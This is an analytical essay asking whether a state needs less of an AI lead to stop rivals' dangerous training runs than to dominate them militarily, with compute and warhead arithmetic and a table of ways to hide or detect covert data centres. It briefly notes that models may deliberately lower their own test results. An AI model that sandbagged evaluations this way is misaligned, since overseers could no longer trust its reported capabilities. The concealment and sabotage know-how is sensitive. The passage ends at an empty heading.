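# Does enforcing AI nonproliferation need a smaller lead than military dominance?

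## What is the claim, and what must be understood to judge it?

AI nonproliferation is the effort to keep dangerous artificial intelligence systems from states and groups that do not yet have them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that people who work on AI governance typically use the term for limits on the spread of AI chips, such as export controls. Some strategists imagine a more forceful approach, in which a state that leads in AI finds forbidden projects abroad and stops them by pressure, sabotage or force. In this debate, "enforcement" refers to that approach.

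Their claim is that a leader may need only enough advantage to detect and disrupt its rivals' dangerous training runs, or to field defences good enough to make the rivals' systems tolerable. It would not need enough advantage to win a war. (A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. It counts as dangerous here if the enforcing state judges that the result would probably threaten its security or escape human control.)

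The more familiar plan is to achieve dominance first. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a "US National Project" of this kind, which they think is far too dangerous to attempt. Washington would race to build AI much more capable than human experts, use it to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and then use that advantage to curb AI risks from other countries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014, and *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition: advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

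Military dominance is less demanding than that, but it still requires the ability to defeat a rival in war with acceptable losses, including by neutralising its nuclear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will ever make this possible against a well-prepared nuclear power. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he notes that the defender can use decoys, randomise its movements, cut its systems off from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons, while the attacker can never rehearse the strike under real conditions. If Fearon is right, no plausible lead in AI would give the leader dominance over such a state. The leader would be left with denial, which means preventing the rival from building or using a dangerous system while leaving its armed forces undefeated.

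The claim matters most if AI progress is gradual. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essays did much to popularise the idea of a race, wrote that after a rapid burst of AI progress "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). A leader in that position would gain the power to deny rivals advanced AI and the power to dominate them militarily at almost the same moment, so the claim would be true but of little use. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes progress as more gradual, so that very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival that has only today's systems but give no decisive advantage over one that is slightly behind. In that case, a leader might be able to enforce nonproliferation even though military dominance stayed out of reach.

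### Two objections

Rivals can hide or disperse their computing power. Most proposals for restraining AI cap the amount of computation in a training run, and *The Closing Window* (2026) sets out two conditions for such a cap to work. Advanced models must require large, monitored clusters of chips, and models that fit under the cap must stay harmless. Distributed training, in which a developer trains one model across several sites, could break the first condition. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that, of the enforcement problems it examines, detecting hidden capacity is the most likely to fail as the cap comes down. The cap has to come down because better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a dangerous capability requires. Meanwhile, better hardware and training methods that need less data traffic between sites let developers fit the same computation into smaller buildings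 or onto consumer graphics cards. *How to Catch a GPU* is about international agreements, whose members presumably accept some inspection. A state acting alone against an unwilling rival would start with less access.

Enforcement may also start the war it was meant to avoid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how other countries would react if the United States seemed about to acquire powerful AI alone. Fearing for their survival as sovereign states, they might accept a risk of nuclear escalation to prevent it. The paper has attacks on the leader's programme in view, but the reasoning carries over to a rival whose own programme comes under attack, because that rival would be losing the thing it expected to protect it from the leader. *Against racing to AGI* likewise expects states that see themselves falling behind to turn to sabotage and perhaps to missile strikes. (One proposal,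 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would make a standoff out of this, with each power expecting its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI supremacy.)

The objections reinforce each other. As a rival spreads its computing power across more sites, an enforcer has to hit more targets, and the campaign becomes harder to present as anything short of war.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Making one requires many thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar processors, which do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The developer installs the chips in a data centre, links them with fast cables so that they work as one machine, and supplies electricity and cooling on the scale of a sizeable town. "Compute" usually means the resulting processing power, but *Agreements Have a Clock*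 (Gan, 2026) uses the word for the chips, the data centres and the electricity together.

The developer then starts the training run. The model begins as a huge set of random numbers called weights. The chips process text and other data, measure the error in the model's predictions, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this for weeks or months. Afterwards the developer usually trains the model further on tasks whose results it can grade, such as writing code that has to run. The result is a file containing the final weights. Anyone who copies the file has the model without having paid to train it.

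Running a finished model, which is called inference, also needs chips. Gan treats the uses of compute as competing for one stock, since a chip that a laboratory is using to serve customers can't also be training stronger models or doing safety research. The timing of a strike therefore matters to an enforcer. A strike on the data centre during training may prevent the model from being created. A later strike destroys machines that the rival would want for running the model, but the weights may already be stored elsewhere.

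The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that the chips perform. The total is the product of four quantities.

Total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of training

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and gets 40% of that speed out of them for 100 days. The training run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take 1,000 days, nearly three years. So a covert project, one that a state hides from others, can use fewer chips by training for longer, though frontier systems will have advanced by the time it finishes. Barnett and Scher think that training compute alone will probably be an insufficient proxy for how dangerous a system is, because algorithmic progress lets developers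 get more out of each operation.

Chips are nonetheless the easiest part of the process to track. Algorithms are information, and Barnett and Scher judge that developers guard their algorithmic secrets, and potentially their weights, so poorly that both can readily cross borders. Electricity is used by every other industry too. Advanced AI chips are physical objects that very few companies know how to make. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the supply chain is so concentrated and intricate that fairly light monitoring of a few key suppliers would rule out a secret supply chain. It was written by people who want a worldwide halt to advanced AI and so have a reason to find this easy, but the point about concentration holds without their wider case. Chip accounting relies on that concentration.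 Inspectors or intelligence services follow chips from factory to data centre so that they can tell when some are missing. This is harder for chips that were delivered years ago or that a rival makes for itself.

### AGI, superintelligence and two kinds of fear

Strategists use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely. Kreps and colleagues imposed no definition on the contributors to their volume. They note that most definitions describe a system that performs valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general range of work and with some autonomy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher bar, requiring AGI to perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is well beyond this level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial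 Superintelligence* (2025) defines it as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". An enforcer can't use any of these definitions to identify which data centre to worry about, which is one reason proposals count FLOP instead.

The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. If AI systems can do AI research, each generation can help build a better one, and the process may become self-reinforcing. The literature calls this an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents arguably show its early stages, but they grant that sceptics expect procurement, production and other practical bottlenecks to slow the effects.

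A state might fear a rival's superintelligence because the rival controls it. Rendall and colleagues report the worry that such a system could cancel the other side's nuclear deterrent by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by creating a missile defence that stops every missile. Fearon's doubts apply here, but governments act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' volume, observes that fear of a disarming strike could motivate a preventive attack even if the strike is technically impossible.

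The same state might fear the system because nobody controls it. Researchers do not yet know how to ensure that an AI much more capable than its makers will keep to the goals they intended, and one that did not could endanger everyone, including its makers. Rendall and colleagues add this danger of losing control to the older dangers of being overtaken and of unintended war.

The claim depends heavily on which of these fears is driving policy. If leaders fear a system that a rival controls, the size of their lead matters directly, because they can hope to counter it with better systems of their own. Being ahead is much less reassuring when the fear is a system out of control, and hurrying to stay ahead can bring on the same disaster at home. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes this central to its case against racing, arguing that the assumptions that would justify a race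 also imply a higher risk of both great-power war and loss of control. However, a rival government has its own reasons not to build something it cannot control, which gives the enforcer room for persuasion that it lacks when the fear is a controlled weapon.

### Three ways to measure a lead

A lead in AI can mean at least three things, and a state may be far ahead in one sense but barely ahead in another.

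Most public discussion measures a lead in model capability, as the number of months since the leader's models could first do what the follower's can do now. A lead can also be measured in compute, the processing power available to each side, or by whether one side has a specific tool, such as a system for cyber operations, that can do something the other can neither match nor block.

The United States and China show how far the measures can diverge. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, produces just 4% of the American firm Nvidia's aggregate compute in 2026. Yet the same paper puts American models only "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic develops one of the leading American model families and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it is no neutral party. It blames the mismatch on loopholes in the controls and on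 distillation, in which a laboratory trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. (The paper also gives an elevenfold American advantage in compute, but that is an estimate for a future in which Washington tightens the controls.)

Its example of a specific tool is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software weaknesses and chain them together without human help. For a state that wants to break into a rival's data centre, a few months of sole access to such a model could be worth more than an equally long lead on a general test of reasoning.

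A lead measured in months can also mislead because it doesn't show how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. Gan separates this catch-up time from the calendar lag, which is the number of months just described. In his model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, because at first it gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. A follower with the same lag and as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario and did not estimate them from data on real countries, so the direction of the effect deserves more weight than the figures.

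A leader may not know how far ahead it is. Barnett and Scher give reasons to distrust tests of a rival's models. Developers, or the models themselves, may deliberately lower the test results, and developers can lock abilities behind a password. Chips are easier to count, but the American and Chinese figures show that chip counts are an imprecise measure of capability.

### The nuclear model

The word "nonproliferation" comes from the nuclear field. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, five states kept their nuclear weapons and agreed to pursue disarmament, while the other parties promised never to acquire any. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. In practice the system controls enriched uranium and plutonium, without which nobody can build a bomb, and the plants that produce them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency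 (IAEA) check that governments do not divert this material to weapons. The treaty leaves the details of inspection to agreements between each country and the agency. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites this as a precedent for a treaty on superintelligence. The IAEA cannot force governments to comply, but its board can report a violator to the United Nations Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the action, and those five are the same states that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. When the Council does not act, individual states sometimes do, with sanctions, sabotage or air strikes.

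In the AI version, chips take the place of uranium and plutonium. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' volume, explain why the comparison is poor. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and infrastructure that outsiders can observe. AI's civilian and military uses are deeply entangled and often functionally identical, so checking on them means looking into a state's military and economic secrets. An inspector who finds an undeclared enrichment plant has a fair idea of its purpose, but a data centre full of advanced chips may be training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, and it can switch between the two without any change to the building.

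## Why might stopping a rival's AI be easier than defeating the rival?

The main reason to think that stopping a rival's AI is easier than defeating the rival is that a training run is more fragile than a nuclear arsenal. A training run needs chips, electricity, cables and engineers all at the same time, so an attacker can stop it by cutting off whichever is most vulnerable. A nuclear arsenal still deters if a few of its weapons would survive an attack, so an attacker who wants to disarm a nuclear power has to destroy nearly all of them at once.

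| | Military dominance | Denial |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Nearly every silo, mobile launcher, submarine and bomber, with up-to-the-minute positions for those that move | The data centres, power supply or staff behind a dangerous project |
| Disrupting | Destroy nearly all the weapons before the rival can launch them, and beat its other forces | Halt the training run before it finishes |
| Room for error | Almost none, because the surviving weapons can destroy cities | Some, because the enforcer can attack a missed site again while training lasts |
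| Repeating | Unnecessary if the strike works | Necessary whenever the rival rebuilds or starts elsewhere |
| Surviving the response | The rival has little left to respond with | The rival keeps its whole arsenal |

The last two rows favour dominance. A state that had disarmed its rival could send in inspectors and keep them there. If it had only wrecked one data centre, the rival would still have all its weapons and a strong reason to hide its next project better.

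Denial also has less room for error when it must be repeated. Suppose an enforcer has a 90% chance of finding and stopping any given project, and the rival starts ten. The chance of stopping all ten is only about 35%, rising to about 90% if the chance per project is 99%. A leader that fears a system under the rival's control may be able to tolerate one missed project, but if the fear is loss of control, one miss could be as final as one surviving submarine.

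### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of a rival's 600 nuclear warheads, independently of the rest, an average of 600 × 0.01 = 6 warheads survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.98% chance of destroying each one.

China's arsenal is about this size. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that it has approximately 620 warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2026) give the same number for January 2026 in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, but the two estimates are not independent because both researchers worked on each. The Pentagon's figure for 2024 was in the low 600s. Kristensen and colleagues say they can reproduce a total above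 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to China's new missile silos. If China has 620 warheads, an average of 6.2 would survive the attack, and the chance that none would survive is about 0.2%. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Against 1,000, the same attacker would leave ten on average and would destroy them all about once in 23,000 attempts.

The assumption of independence can understate the attacker's chances. Kristensen and colleagues report that China is thought to store nearly all its warheads apart from the launchers, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that perhaps up to 34 were deployed with operational forces in January. If, for illustration, the 600 warheads sat in 12 depots of 50 and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each depot, the average number of survivors would still be six, but the chance that none survived would rise to about 89%. A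 failed strike would leave at least 50 warheads intact. A country that stores its weapons this way is more exposed to a surprise attack than the simple calculation implies, but it can remove much of that exposure by dispersing them once it fears an attack.

### Could AI make a disarming strike work?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for the claim in its title. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, lists six things an attacker must manage together. It must prevent the victim from launching on warning (before the first warhead lands), find and destroy the submarines, find and destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, and intercept whatever survives. Its leaders must also overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks all of this is physically possible but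 has been too expensive, and that AI could lower the cost by automating most of the design and engineering work.

He measures the obstacle by the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on an additional weapon with what the other side must spend to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the advantage shifts to the defender, and therefore to a state that plans to strike first and then intercept its rival's surviving missiles.

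The hardware he has in mind would mostly be scaled up from systems that exist or that governments have planned. Radar satellites can, in certain conditions, detect the surface wake of a moving submarine, and satellites carrying lasers could see down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Both would locate submarines only temporarily, so underwater drones would have to follow them continuously. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which he thinks might cut the deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make the attack politically thinkable. His longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, adds a shield of about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. It finds that the strike would be most feasible as a surprise attack in peacetime, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons and only a handful of submarines are at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast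 could arrive in under ten minutes, and he estimates that leaders need more than fifteen to assess a warning and order a response.

The cost estimate is the weak point of this argument. Pimpale predicts that AI could make military hardware cheaper by an order of magnitude, but in his example the interceptor's price has to fall a hundredfold. A tenfold fall would bring it to $1 million, the same as the missile. His evidence comes from the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development takes 28–48% of spending and administration and sales another 21–22%. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Any further savings would have to come from manufacturing, testing and materials, which make up the rest. He does give reasons to expect savings there too. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses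 to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand.

The argument also requires that the victim's costs not fall, which takes a long lead in model capability. Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to get ready to strike after gaining a sufficient AI lead, and he puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. A follower seven months behind would reach the leader's starting point within the first year of building and could begin to cut its own costs. The strike therefore depends on the gap widening. Pimpale expects this, perhaps rightly, because stronger AI speeds up AI research and because governments may stop secrets from leaking between laboratories.

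Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace were much more doubtful in a November 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Winter-Levy says that seawater blocks radar almost completely, so submarines must be found by sound, but that the oceans are getting noisier and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. The defender can also make its submarines and land-based launchers harder to find with cheap measures of the kind Fearon lists, such as playing submarine recordings through underwater loudspeakers, hanging netting over roads or driving the launchers faster. None of these needs AI as good as the attacker's. Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine is enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

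They also doubt that a government with such a capability would use it. Nobody can rehearse the strike, as Fearon also notes, so a president would have to launch hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons because an AI system reported that it had found everything. A strike that was 95% effective would change little, since it would leave 30 of 600 warheads. The United States held a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it against the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate a pre-emptive attack.

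Both sides agree that the outcome depends on whether the threatened state can adapt as fast as the attacker improves. Pimpale thinks the attacker's better AI will let it complete each round of measure and countermeasure faster. Winter-Levy concedes to Rodriguez that there could be dangerous periods when AI advances faster than the defender's bureaucracy can respond. He also distinguishes between visible and hidden threats, which fits poorly with Pimpale's scenario. Ocean sensors and missile shields are visible, so a rival can start responding while the attacker is still building them. An AI system that extracts much more from intelligence the attacker already collects might go unnoticed. That makes it more worrying for a defender, though it does nothing to stop the warheads that survive. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the most plausible path may be cyberattacks on the networks that connect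 leaders to their weapons, since even a command bunker 700 metres underground is useless if its orders can't get out.

A sudden jump to superintelligence would put all of these estimates in doubt. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* accepts that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" able to override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. But it warns that the comparison with the atomic bomb may exaggerate how soon the effects would be felt. Armed forces still have to build, test and learn to use whatever an AI system designs.

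Disarming one rival would not amount to a decisive strategic advantage either. After a perfect strike on China, the United States would still face Russia, whose stockpile Kristensen and Korda put at perhaps 4,400 warheads. Pimpale accordingly defines decisive strategic advantage as the ability to incapacitate all other states' nuclear arsenals simultaneously without receiving unacceptable damage. Bostrom defines it as complete world domination, which requires more, because a disarmed country can still refuse to obey. Winter-Levy gives the examples of Vietnam and the Taliban, which both outlasted an American military with unquestioned technological superiority.

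On present evidence, the sceptics have the stronger case for the next several years. Even Pimpale dates the capability to the mid-2030s, and his mechanism requires large, visible construction and a lead that lasts through it. If dangerous training runs come sooner, a leader that wants to stop them will have to do so while its rival still has a working deterrent. Pursuing dominance also creates risks in the meantime. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear-armed states are less likely to integrate AI in ways that speed up escalation when they are confident of their second-strike capability, their ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. A leader that tried to take that confidence away would therefore make its rival more dangerous for years before achieving dominance.

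### Where the idea of a lower bar comes from

Some writers expected attempts to slow AI to fail because jurisdictions compete, and they pointed to the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) takes up this argument and discusses how software at least as capable as skilled humans differs from nuclear weapons.

In a later abstract, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) write that a state slightly behind in technology can ordinarily use its older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter a rival with better drones. An intelligence explosion would change this by packing many generations of technology into a few months. A rival only months behind might then be so far behind in technology that the leader could safely disarm it. Early AI systems that gave some powers a decisive advantage "might be used to enforce safety regulations thereafter".

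So their enforcer wins first and enforces afterwards, and a lead of a few months is enough only because they assume extremely fast progress. They do not ask whether a smaller advantage would be enough, but they do give a reason to want it to be. A state that cheats on a nuclear agreement can still be punished afterwards, but a state that completes a covert intelligence explosion might be able to withstand any later sanctions, so enforcement that waits for proof of success could come too late.

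Holden Karnofsky's *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022) comes closer to separating the two goals. He imagines a company, "Magma", that expects to develop transformative AI within a year and has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy a comparable system. He also imagines an international agency, "IAIA", that tracks such projects and tries to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. He assumes that both mean well and trust each other. Magma works on security and on making its systems safe, while the agency monitors other developers and spreads good practice. Once Magma has powerful, safe systems, it can deploy them to reduce the danger from everyone else's and use them to help build better ones, so that cautious developers stay ahead as a group.

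He turns to force only if this fails. The agency might then recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI projects "by any means necessary", including cyberattacks and a credible threat of military intervention. Advanced AI could help governments do this by giving them better surveillance and weapons. His goal is more modest than dominance, since he mostly pictures the same governments still ruling the same populations afterwards.

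Karnofsky's scenario gives Magma a lead of six months to two years so that it has time for safety work. He doesn't derive the figure from what finding and stopping a foreign project would take, so it isn't an estimate of the lead that enforcement requires. The lead also belongs to a company, while the coercion would come from governments whose own position he doesn't specify. In his account, the agency's main asset is informal legitimacy, and he doesn't say what happens when the incautious developer is a nuclear-armed state that rejects the agency's advice.

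Suppose a government has convincing evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI first, within two years. It can accept this, which avoids a fight but leaves the rival free to cut corners on safety or impose its own values. It can negotiate an agreement on safety tests and permitted uses before deployment, if each side can show that it is keeping its word. Or it can threaten the rival's programme, starting with sanctions and escalating to sabotage and air strikes.

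Coercion is attractive because a state can attempt it alone. But sanctions and covert operations are more likely to delay a determined rival than to stop it, and when they fall short, the next step up is more dangerous. A negotiated agreement is therefore arguably the least bad of the three, backed by threats to get the rival to negotiate.

The worried state need not be ahead in AI at all. It needs accurate knowledge of the rival's programme and some means of hurting it, such as control over banking, cloud computing or chip supply, or the ability to break into a data centre. Pimpale makes a similar point about a lagging nuclear power that fears being disarmed, whose options include disrupting the leader's supply chain, poisoning its training data and sabotaging its training runs. If a follower can do these things, they clearly require less than military dominance, and they may require skill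 in one specific tool rather than a lead in model capability. Neither argument establishes how large an advantage in that tool would be enough.

### The war that enforcement might start anyway

The rival may treat an attack on its AI project as the start of a war, a possibility the argument so far leaves out. If it retaliates, the enforcer must either back down, which would leave its next threat with little credibility, or strike back. If both sides keep escalating, the enforcer must be able to win a war at the highest level of escalation, or at least be ready to fight one, which is the requirement that denial was supposed to avoid. On this argument, denial does not need a smaller lead than dominance whenever the target has a second-strike capability and cares enough about its AI programme to use it.

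The usual theory of nuclear deterrence partly supports the objection. As Winter-Levy explains to Rodriguez, contests between nuclear powers depend less on which side has more weapons or a bigger economy than on which will run a higher risk of escalation. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues Russia cares about enough. He thinks coercion reaches its limit at core interests such as territorial integrity and the survival of the regime. A government that believes its survival depends on advanced AI will count its training runs among those interests. Pimpale also thinks direct attacks on data centres or researchers would be likely to start wars.

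Suppose an attack on the rival's AI project has a chance *q* of leading to general war and a chance *r* of averting a disaster of similar size. As a rough rule that ignores smaller harms, the attack makes sense only if *q* is less than *r*. Repeated attacks make this condition harder to meet, since ten attacks that each carry a 2% risk of war carry a combined risk of about 18%. A larger lead in AI could change *q* in either direction. It might lower the risk by allowing sabotage so discreet that the rival blames a technical fault, or raise it by convincing the rival that it has little time left.

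Nuclear powers have, however, faced serious attacks without resorting to general war. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed strategic bombers, part of Russia's nuclear force, on their airfields, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy's account allows for such cases, because a ceiling on coercion still permits a good deal of coercion below it. A state that has lost a data centre to sabotage still has to decide whether the loss justifies a nuclear exchange, and it will usually have less dangerous ways to respond.

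These cases show that attacking a nuclear power does not always commit the attacker to total war. An enforcer can therefore stop a project without being able to win such a war, as long as the rival decides each time that restraint is the better choice. But the border wars were fought over limited territory, and Russia kept most of its deterrent after losing the bombers. A rival barred from ever having advanced AI would have to accept a permanent disadvantage, and keep accepting it through every further attack. That would give it more reason to fight than Moscow had over the loss of some aircraft.

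## Could a rival hide a large data centre?

An enforcer has to find a forbidden training run before it can decide whether stopping it is worth the risk of war. A state with good satellites and spies would probably notice a run's data centre if it were one large site, but might not learn what the chips inside were doing. A site disguised from the start would be harder to detect.

Suppose a rival wants to use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and has 100,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a GPU released in 2022. (Analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" to add up mixed stocks.) The chip speed is the same as in the earlier example, and the chips again achieve 40% of it in practice.

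5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

A data centre with 100,000 chips would draw about 150 MW, judging by Colossus, xAI's supercomputer in Memphis, which needs about 300 MW for 200,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reaches the same figure by adding up the equipment's power needs. The GPUs need about 70 MW, and the rest goes to other processors, power supplies and network switches. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives about 130 MW.

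Heavy industry routinely uses this much power. An aluminium smelter needs roughly 14 MWh for each tonne of metal, so a small one that makes 100,000 tonnes a year draws about 160 MW continuously. Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that collects data on AI, equates 30 GW with 2.5% of China's average grid load, so 150 MW would be about 1/8,000 of that load. Nobody could pick it out of national statistics, though the local electricity company would know about such a customer.

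### What can outsiders see?

| Sign | Who can see it without the owner's consent | How the owner can mask it |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Anyone who buys satellite images | Build inside an existing factory, or underground |
| Cooling equipment | Anyone who buys high-resolution images | Put the fans under a roof, or cool with river or sea water |
| Heat | Operators of thermal satellites | Release it into water, or build beside a plant that is already hot |
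| Power draw | The electricity company, and any spy or hacker inside it | Generate power on site, or take over the supply of a closed factory |
| Grid connection | Anyone who buys satellite images | Bury the cables and roof over the substation |
| Specialised suppliers | Customs services, the suppliers' own governments, informers | Buy through front companies, or order extra parts for a declared site |
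| Staff | Foreign intelligence services, and anyone a worker talks to | Employ a small, vetted and closely watched group |
| Network traffic | Services that tap cables or break into networks | Keep the site offline and carry data in on disks |

Cooling equipment is probably the most useful sign, because nearly all the electricity a data centre uses leaves it as heat. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts can tell a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of fan-topped cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. The site in the example is 15 times larger. A rival that kept to 10,000 chips would need about four years for the same run, unless it linked several such sites. But the 10 MW limit applies to sites whose owners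 have made no special effort to hide them.

Thermal images add evidence that a site is running. SatVu, which sells these images, claims that its picture of an American data centre shows which parts are active and which are dormant. Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, reports that the company found heat in the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards of a bitcoin mine, the same places as at the data centre. An analyst could tell that both sites were busy, but not what either was computing.

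Monitoring the electricity supply would require infiltrating the grid operator, and a rival might bypass the grid altogether. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state with a naval reactor programme may be able to power the site covertly, though it would also have to hide the reactor.

People may be harder to conceal than machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centres. Any of these people could reveal a secret project. However, a government can limit how many people know about it, and will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

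Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking how a state uses thousands of AI chips: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They treat satellite images, public records, suppliers' documents and inspections of suspect sites only as supplements. They think inspectors guided by images and public records would struggle to find a data centre that is hidden, for example underwater, and has strong operational security.

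Most of Baker and colleagues' six methods are of little use to an enforcer acting alone. Chip features, taps, sensors and interviews all need the other side's cooperation, and whistleblower programmes work much better with it. That leaves intelligence, whose effectiveness they call unclear. But they add that hiding a data centre creates new witnesses. A state that builds underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that have done it before, and someone there may talk or have their messages intercepted.

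### How well do outsiders map data centres today?

Civilian researchers already use commercial images and public documents to find a large share of the world's AI data centres. Epoch AI's public database opened in late 2025 with 13 large American sites. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI estimated that these sites accounted for about 15% of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide by then. By November 2026 it estimated the database's coverage at 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%.

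The researchers usually start with a company announcement, a news report or a social media post, and look for the site in satellite images. They count the cooling units and the fans on each, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and infer the power of the computers from that. By their own assessment, 80% of these power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They have also made larger mistakes, such as at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where they mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

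One Chinese site in the database is close in size to the worked example. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia held about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026 and used 170 MW. Epoch AI dates the land clearing to October 2023 and the first building's opening to June 2025, when smears of colour in images of the cooling fans showed that the blades were turning. It confirmed later stages from water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside.

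An enforcer watching a similar site would have had about 20 months' warning before the first chips ran, compared with less than five months for the training run itself. But Huawei was not trying to hide its site. An official ceremony marked the start of construction, and the local government announced the completion of a later building. The case shows how much outsiders can learn about a known site. Finding one whose owner has kept it out of the news is harder.

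Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses some data centres. Some leave no public trace, and the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a lot of compute. Permits provide a lot of information in parts of the United States, but not everywhere. Chinese substations are often indoors, and the standard Amazon data centre, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips run hotter. Even when it has mapped a site well, it often cannot tell who is using the site.

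A major intelligence service also has spies, intercepted messages and better satellites, so it presumably knows about many of the sites that Epoch AI has missed. It is much less certain how well it would do against a rival determined to hide a site. The difficulty of hiding a site also depends on its size. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. By the same measure, the 100,000-chip site would have about 9%. A rival that wanted to match the largest sites in secret would have to hide more than ten times the computing capacity of either.

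### Can the enforcer count chips instead?

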